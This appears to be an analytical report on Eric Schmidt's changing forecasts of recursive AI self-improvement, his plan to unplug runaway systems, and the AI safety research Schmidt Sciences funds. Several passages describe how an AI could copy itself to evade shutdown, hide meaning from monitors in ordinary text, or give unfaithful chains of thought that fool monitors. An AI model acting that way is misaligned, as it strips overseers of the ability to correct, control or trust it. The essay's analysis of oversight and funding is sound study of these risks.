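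Schmidt became more cautious during 2025. In July he forecast "specialized AI savants in every field within five years" in a LinkedIn post quoted in Dave Smith's *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (2025). In November he said on the Moonshots Podcast (2025) that real superintelligence would probably need "another algorithmic breakthrough". At the Harvard Kennedy School in December he said of recursive self-improvement, "This is not true today." According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, his reason was that people running a huge data centre still have to tell the system to learn.

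Schmidt's position on when AI self-improvement would happen changed from "now" in April to "not today" in December. AI was doing more of the research by December, so he must have changed what he meant by self-improvement. The December meaning is better, but anyone who took the April remark at face value would have been preparing to unplug the systems.

Schmidt describes an industry forecast that AI will reach superintelligence within two to three years. He calls it the San Francisco consensus because everyone he knows there believes it. He explained the reasoning at the Abundance Summit in March 2026 (The Singju Post, 2026). In this scenario, a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI research agent. Agents need no housing or pay, so only electricity limits their number, and the company might run a million. The agents use test scores to check whether they are making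 progress. Progress that was already fast then accelerates sharply until it produces superintelligence.

Schmidt also suggested that believers find this so convincing because they are watching AI overtake their own skills. He has programmed since high school, and said he had looked at AI's work and thought, "My God, I'm over." His reaction is a reason to take AI programming seriously, but it is weaker evidence about research, where a result can take months to judge and a good question may be harder to find than the answer.

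According to The Sociable, Schmidt said in December 2025 that people in San Francisco expected recursive self-improvement in two years, and added, "I double that to four years." The doubling looks like a rule of thumb, and would put self-improvement in late 2029. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave 2027 or 2028 at a Berkeley summit last summer, according to Bao (2026), writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn. Forecasters outside the big laboratories disagree too. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Schmidt's forecast is on the cautious side for the industry, but it is not an outlier.

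In March 2026 Schmidt still said of self-improvement that "it's not happening yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing research on it, and found that scientists did not agree on an approach and that laboratory tests worked only in limited cases, which he called "kind of demos". His clearest test for real self-improvement was being able to tell a system: "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned." This is almost word for word the command he had used in his hospital story to show why self-improvement is dangerous.

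Schmidt again discussed the limits of AI in an October 2026 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. InternetUA's *Artificial Intelligence Will Change Everything* (2026, in Ukrainian) summarises him as saying that AI cannot yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data. For example, a model given all the mathematics known in 1902 could not discover general relativity. But the same summary says that in the previous month AI had solved ten mathematical problems long thought unsolvable. A solution to an open problem is new knowledge by any ordinary standard, so the claim can hold only if it is narrowed to inventing whole new theories. InternetUA also gives a forecast of AGI in five to ten years, but attributes it to unnamed experts, so it is unclear whether Schmidt shares it.

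### The disaster he expects and who should hold the plug

At the March summit the host, Peter Diamandis, reminded Schmidt that he had earlier suggested the world might need a modest Chernobyl-like event before it took AI safety seriously. Schmidt stood by this as a prediction, not a wish. He had in mind a biological or nuclear attack somehow caused by AI, "hopefully a small one". He expected American and Chinese leaders to meet afterward, despite their rivalry, because they would face the same danger.

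His other remarks in 2026 were mostly about jobs and public opinion. In July he and more than 200 economists and technology leaders signed an open letter organised by Stanford's digital economy lab. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the letter's forecast that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and its warning about large-scale job losses. The signatories ask for economic guardrails and institutions. The quoted passages do not mention self-improvement or extinction, so we can infer little from his signature about his views on either.

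Schmidt told Tangen in October that a company of 10,000 probably has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need" (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). In November he complained to Axios that "we talk about all the negatives without talking the positives" (TechRadar, *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*). Schmidt himself has talked a fair amount about the negatives, including by comparing AI risk with Chernobyl.

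"The future of intelligence... should not be left to people like me," Schmidt told ABC, in a passage quoted by Futurism. He wanted a wider consensus on guardrails, with a role for government. In the Harvard talk he expected "a very serious regulatory response" once recursive self-improvement began, and said this made sense to him. He does not rely on companies to stop by themselves in any of these remarks, but he has not named an institution that should decide when to stop. In December 2025 he said only that "somebody's going to have to raise their hand" and say things had gone too far, and he admitted that nobody had agreed where that point was.

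Fore reports that Schmidt owns about 1 per cent of Anthropic, a stake that would be worth some $20 billion if the company went public at its $2 trillion target. He would lose a great deal if a regulator shut down its best models. This doesn't show that money shaped his views, but it supports his own point that people like him should not make that decision alone.

### Whether anyone has crossed the line

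The best evidence on AI-led AI research also comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and people supervised the work.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic in November. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help, "with substantial uncertainty". On those figures, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice. That effect is large but well short of the tenfold speed-up that Schmidt and his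 co-authors imagined in the strategy paper.

Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) adds that a company about to sell shares has reason to advertise acceleration, but still concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement is under way. AI companies train their agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, each with tasks and marking schemes designed by a human expert. AI agents now help build these workplaces too.

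Whether all this trips Schmidt's wire depends on which of his definitions one uses.

| What Schmidt counted as self-improvement | Evidence in 2026 | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 10–20% of research code (April 2025) | Anthropic said in May that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code | Yes, several times over |
| AI learns without anyone telling it to (December 2025) | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, under supervision | No |
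| AI learns and makes discoveries on one open-ended command (March 2026) | Schmidt said in March that this did not work, and researchers still called goal-setting an obstacle in September | Apparently not |

The researchers in the last row spoke on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In Zhang's *How Far Are We from RSI?* (2026, in Chinese), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says a self-driving loop would need an AI that can propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, for a long time, without going off course. His description is close to what Schmidt asked for in March, but more exact.

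Schmidt's condition is too vague to act on, because whether it is met or far from met depends on the month in which he stated it. Claude's share of the research rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but even in the strict version Schmidt does not say whether to worry at 50 per cent, at 90 per cent, or only once no human supervises the work. Waiting for full autonomy would mean waiting until events, by his own account, start to move very fast. Critics of the strategy paper made the same complaint about its red line.

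The language condition is easier to check because a developer can require agents to communicate in plain text and keep the logs. But agents could still hide meaning in ordinary English, or exchange so much text that nobody reads it. In Schmidt's Harvard account, the unreadable language also appears some years after AGI, which would make it a late warning.

A usable tripwire would need a numerical threshold set in advance, such as a limit on the share of research that AI carries out without human approval, and outsiders who can see the evidence. METR had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders do, but it still could not publish the evidence that had persuaded it most.

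### Whether unplugging would work

A company can switch off a data centre, but Stephanopoulos asked whether a superintelligent system could prevent that. Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", which restates the plan without defending it. A system able to hack into a hospital for electricity, as in Schmidt's own story, could presumably also copy itself to a computer with a different power supply, which would make it harder to shut down.

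He also told ABC that "humans will not be able to police AI" and that AI systems should do it. This is compatible with keeping a person ready to unplug the system if AI monitors watch for trouble at machine speed and the person makes the decision. That is a sensible division of labour, but the person would rely almost entirely on the monitor's report, which could be unreliable if the monitor shares the faults of the system it is watching.

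There is also more than one AI system to unplug. Schmidt guessed in March that the world had room for at least ten companies at the frontier, a few of them in China, where developers publish their models' weights for anyone to run. He also said that AI progress is "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". Perhaps he means that nobody can stop the whole field, but an operator can still stop one dangerous system. That would be enough for an accident in a single laboratory, but not for the San Francisco consensus, in which every company is heading for the same threshold and the first to unplug its system falls behind. The strategy paper's point about dependence also applies, since switching AI off becomes more disruptive as more of the economy relies on it.

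"I want to win the AI race," Schmidt said in March, adding, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down." He said it was not okay for 13-year-olds to be killing themselves because of a chatbot, and harm to children was the only line he then named that AI must not cross. Dnevnik.ba reported in September that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly called for slower AI development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

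Unplugging therefore depends on rivals agreeing to act together, which Schmidt expects only after a tragedy. Waiting for one could work if it is an AI-assisted attack that kills few enough people for the world to learn from it. It is a bad plan for recursive self-improvement, where, according to his strategy paper, there may be no second attempt.

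## What Schmidt Sciences funds and how far it matches its founder's views

Schmidt talks about unplugging dangerous AI, but the safety research that Schmidt Sciences funds is mostly about understanding AI systems and supervising them while they run. The organisation also funds a good deal of work to make AI more useful, especially to scientists.

### AI2050

AI2050, which has given fellowships to AI researchers since 2022, is the programme closest to Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences credits him and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, with conceiving it, and the two co-chair it. Fellows start by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, then ask which problems people had to solve to get there.

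Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023, lists ten problems. The first is to overcome the scientific obstacles to more powerful AI, including AGI. The third is to keep such systems safe and under control, including those that improve or rewrite themselves. The eighth concerns competition between countries and companies, and its examples include autonomous weapons, races that sacrifice safety, and treaties that states can verify. The tenth, taken from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is how people would live once they no longer had to worry about money.

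AI2050 supports both more powerful AI and ways of controlling it. Schmidt takes much the same position, saying he wants to win the AI race but warning about where it might lead.

In December 2024, Schmidt Sciences promised up to $12 million to 25 new fellows in its AI2050 program (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). The next year 28 fellows shared $18 million, which brought the total to 99 fellows, according to the University of Cambridge. In October 2026 the program named another 28, who will share up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). Six of them are senior fellows, including the philosopher David Danks, who will receive $1 million. If the other five get the same, about $450,000 is left for each of the 22 early-career fellows. AI2050 chooses its fellows through closed nominations, so nobody can apply.

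Schmidt's explanation of the programme is mostly hopeful. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) quotes him calling AI "underhyped, especially when it comes to its potential to benefit humanity". An older Schmidt Futures initiative, which trains scientists to use AI, fits the same outlook. UC San Diego is one of its partners, and it is worth $148 million, more than three times what Schmidt Sciences promised the last three groups of AI2050 fellows combined.

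### The safety grants

Schmidt Sciences launched a separate programme for safety research, AI Safety Science, in February 2025. Its announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), reported $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, provided computing, and OpenAI provided access to its models. Recipients included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan, known for the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

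A second round paid for 20 projects on inference-time compute, the extra computing a model uses to reason at length before it answers. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, which is called a chain of thought. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received one of these grants, worth $300,000, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

The programme is now called the Science of Trustworthy AI, and its 2026 call offers much more money per project. Schmidt Sciences offers up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier, and says it is most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper one. The call has three aims:

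1. Explain and predict misalignment, in particular why models that have gone through safety training still learn goals that fail in new conditions or under pressure.
2. Develop tests that predict how a model will behave in real use, and methods that change what it learns as well as what it says.
3. Find ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot check directly, and deal with the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

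Applications closed on 17 May, and applicants were due to hear back in the summer. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published a list of winners by early December. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* still features only the 47 projects from the first two rounds.

A smaller pilot covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and reducing deception by AI models. Schmidt Sciences also plans a contest between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour without knowing beforehand what it is. This design is sensible because a tool that finds only the deception its makers already knew about would be of little use.

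The other two programmes are joint ventures. The Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute, began in July 2025. Schmidt Sciences joined Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and others in a plan to spend up to $20 million, with grants of up to $1.3 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The announcement doesn't give Schmidt Sciences' share. The project has since made its first 60 awards, and the AI Security Institute puts total support at £27 million.

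In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, in a funding call on multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains that millions of agents built by different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, but most safety tests examine one model at a time. The partners offer up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project. They want realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, secure ways for agents to prove their identity and keep commitments, and methods for monitoring large numbers of agents. They promised decisions in autumn 2026, and these too do not appear to be public yet.

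### What the money buys

*CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports that Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois is measuring how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. His colleague Bo Li is building a virtual environment that automatically attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Li also wants to know how much access to a model a tester needs for different levels of evaluation.

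The strategy paper's inspections and any workable tripwire for self-improvement both depend on the answer to Li's question. Governments cannot negotiate sensibly over access until someone has worked out how much is enough.

Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are working on chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* explains that this reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it, but a monitor that does so will miss the problem if the model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way. Another grant in the same round funds a project titled "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?"

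Daniel Fried, one of the 2026 fellows, studies communication within teams of AI agents. According to Kohlhaas, Fried will look for ways for agents to check one another's commitments and communicate using explicit plans, and for people to understand the checks. Francis Bach, a senior fellow in the same group, wants to build an auditing layer outside an AI system. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says the layer will compare the system's behaviour with explicit safety rules, then assess whether the evidence supports an action, whether the system needs more information, or whether it should defer. Both fellowships have only just begun, so these are still plans.

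### Where the grants and the views meet

| What Schmidt has argued | Closest funding | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches good answers in ways people cannot follow | Interpretability pilot; grants on chains of thought | Close |
| Agents may start talking in a language people cannot read | Multi-agent call; Fried's fellowship | Same problem, different remedy |
| AI will have to police AI | Third aim of the 2026 call; Bach's fellowship | Close |
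| AI that improves itself could escape control | Third aim of the 2026 call; a mention in the AI2050 list | Partial |
| People should unplug runaway systems | No project title in the first two safety rounds | None found |
| AI could help terrorists and hackers | Kang's tests; a grant on removing sensitive knowledge from models | Close, for the technical part |
| States will sabotage rivals that race for superintelligence | The AI2050 list mentions races and treaties | Slight |
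| Governments should track and restrict AI chips | No project title in the first two safety rounds | None found |
| AI will greatly benefit science and health | AI2050; the $148 million science initiative | Close |

On safety, Schmidt Sciences most closely matches Schmidt's views in its concern about the opacity of AI, the central theme of both his books with Kissinger. In *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, the programme's staff compare the development of frontier AI to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that good properties will emerge. They conclude that researchers should look inside the models, which is a more modest conclusion than the one in the books.

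Schmidt Sciences also seeks research that closely matches Schmidt's remark that AI should police AI. Researchers call the method amplified oversight, which means helping a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system. The supervisor might split a hard task into steps that are easy to check, or have two models debate so that each exposes the other's mistakes. The main weakness of Schmidt's version is that AI systems can share faults. Schmidt Sciences wants applicants to address this by finding out which designs still work when several evaluators make the same errors.

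Schmidt would switch agents off if they began communicating in ways people can't read, while Fried hopes to keep them understandable. Fried's approach is more useful if it works, because it could prevent the emergency, but Schmidt's would still be needed if it fails.

The 2026 agenda matches Schmidt's concern about self-improvement only loosely. A system that had improved itself beyond human ability would certainly need the kind of supervision in the third aim, but none of the agenda's dozens of priority questions is specifically about AI that does AI research or builds its own successor. The agenda treats a widening gap between AI and its supervisors as a problem whatever the cause, while Schmidt worries about how fast the gap might widen. Methods that work when it grows over years could fail if it grows in weeks, leaving no time to retest them.

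Schmidt has not publicly discussed most of the agenda's topics. Long passages of the agenda are about whether a safety test measures what it is supposed to measure, whether it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory and whether developers can game it. Schmidt rarely talks about these questions, though a regulator would need answers to them to act on his warnings.

### Deterrence, chips and the Special Competitive Studies Project

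None of the 47 project titles mentions deterrence, chip controls or military competition. Kang's cybersecurity tests come closest because they measure an ability of AI agents that states could use for sabotage, but they don't examine how governments would respond.

AI2050 is broader, and its eighth hard problem includes arms races and verifiable treaties. Fellows could therefore work on much of what the strategy paper discusses, and some of the well over one hundred fellows may have done so. The 2026 projects that universities have described cover other topics, such as robots, scientific agents and how AI might change human values.

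The largest gap between what Schmidt writes and what his philanthropy supports is that the strategy paper treats AI risk largely as a problem of statecraft, while the safety programmes treat it as a scientific problem. The two approaches can work together, because inspecting a rival state's AI requires reliable tests, but having those tests does not give the rival a reason to allow inspections.

The grant rules explain part of the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes lobbying and any research aimed at promoting a specific policy or law. That would rule out a campaign for chip controls, but not obviously a study of whether deterrence is stable, which could be as neutral as any other work in game theory.

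Schmidt also has a think tank that works on these subjects, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The think tank and Schmidt Sciences don't seem to have a settled division of labour, although it would make sense for the first to handle strategy and the second science. Schmidt wrote his main work on deterrence with the heads of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and the Center for AI Safety was also supplying computing to his grantees.

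### Who sets the priorities

The evidence that Schmidt shapes the funding is strongest for AI2050. He helped conceive the programme and still co-chairs it. Manyika says its list of hard problems draws on research and initiatives that both chairmen had been involved in, and on conversations with many experts. This is direct evidence that Schmidt influenced the programme's broad agenda, but not that he picks the fellows or came up with any particular project.

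The list included self-improving systems in June 2023, before Schmidt's 2024 warnings about unplugging them, but this order doesn't show which way the influence ran. He may already have held the view and put it on the list, or the experts may have persuaded him.

The main evidence linking AI Safety Science to Schmidt's views is a press release. In it, Schmidt Sciences described the need for safety protocols, the subject of a Wall Street Journal article by Schmidt, as "a key goal" of the programme, and quoted him on the danger of AI acting against human values. The article is probably the one that Adams dates to 26 January 2024, about a year before the launch, so Schmidt stated the concern before his organisation linked the programme to it. But press offices have good reason to quote a founder, and the release is weak evidence of how the 27 projects were chosen. Michael Belinsky, who led the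 programme, gave a different reason for it in the same release, saying that philanthropy, companies and governments were all underfunding the field.

The Center for AI Safety was providing computing power to Schmidt's grantees in February 2025, and the next month its director, Dan Hendrycks, published the strategy paper with Schmidt. The two men clearly had a working relationship, but Hendrycks could have influenced Schmidt as easily as the other way round. The Center's support for the grantees also does not show that either man chose the research topics.

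There is also some overlap in staff. Schmidt Sciences lists Mark Greaves as executive director of AI2050 and Belinsky as an adviser to it, and both have held senior posts in the organisation's wider AI work. Schmidt's views could easily reach the safety programmes through them, but no public evidence shows whether they have.

Judging from the public record, Schmidt Sciences' staff and their advisers appear to have shaped the 2026 calls. The organization says its staff and external reviewers judge the proposals, and it says in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* that experts in universities, industry and nonprofits informed the agenda. The origins of the multi-agent call are clearer. The Cooperative AI Foundation traces it to three recent papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself, and none from Schmidt or Schmidt Sciences. The foundation does not trace the call to Schmidt's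 story about agents inventing a language, although the story is older than the call and resembles it.

Other funders chose similar subjects without Schmidt. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* sought research on misbehaving language models, making models more transparent, and safety methods that might work for superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 areas. The British and Canadian governments were also backing alignment research. If several funders read the same papers and consult the same few experts, they will produce similar lists. Bengio, for instance, received money from Schmidt Sciences and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

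A better test of whether Schmidt dictates the safety grants is whether they cover ideas more particular to him, such as mutual sabotage and keeping someone ready to unplug an AI system. None of the grant titles mention these ideas, and at least one grant went to a prominent sceptic of claims about AI. This is evidence against close control, but he could still have influenced the larger decision to fund AI safety at all.

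### Shared interests with AI companies

Schmidt Sciences works closely with the companies whose products its grantees study, and Schmidt has a financial interest in at least one of them. His reported stake in Anthropic would be worth about two thousand times the first round of safety grants at the company's target valuation. Anthropic is also a partner in the Alignment Project. OpenAI gives grantees access to its models, and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter has received a grant and advises the Alignment Project. Schmidt used to run Google, whose DeepMind lab helped design the multi-agent call.

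This creates a risk of a conflict of interest. A researcher who relies on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, and a founder with shares in AI companies gains if the public comes to trust those companies' products. None of this shows that anyone has altered a grant or a result.

There are reasonable answers to the concern. Academics can hardly study the most capable models without help from the companies that own them. Schmidt Sciences also argues that someone else should pay for basic safety research because its benefits go to everyone, which gives companies too little commercial reason to do it. It is also harder to suppress unwelcome findings when researchers funded through the multi-agent call normally keep the rights to their work and AI2050 research, according to Schmidt Sciences, is published and open-source.

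They have less effect on which questions get studied. The purpose of the Science of Trustworthy AI is to control the risks of frontier systems while "enabling their trustworthy deployment", which assumes that companies will keep deploying them. Research on whether companies should slow down would not fit easily within that purpose. The assumption suits Schmidt's interests as an investor in AI, and he also expresses it in public. Many safety researchers with no financial stake in AI work on the same assumption, so it is hard to separate his financial interest from his honest opinion.
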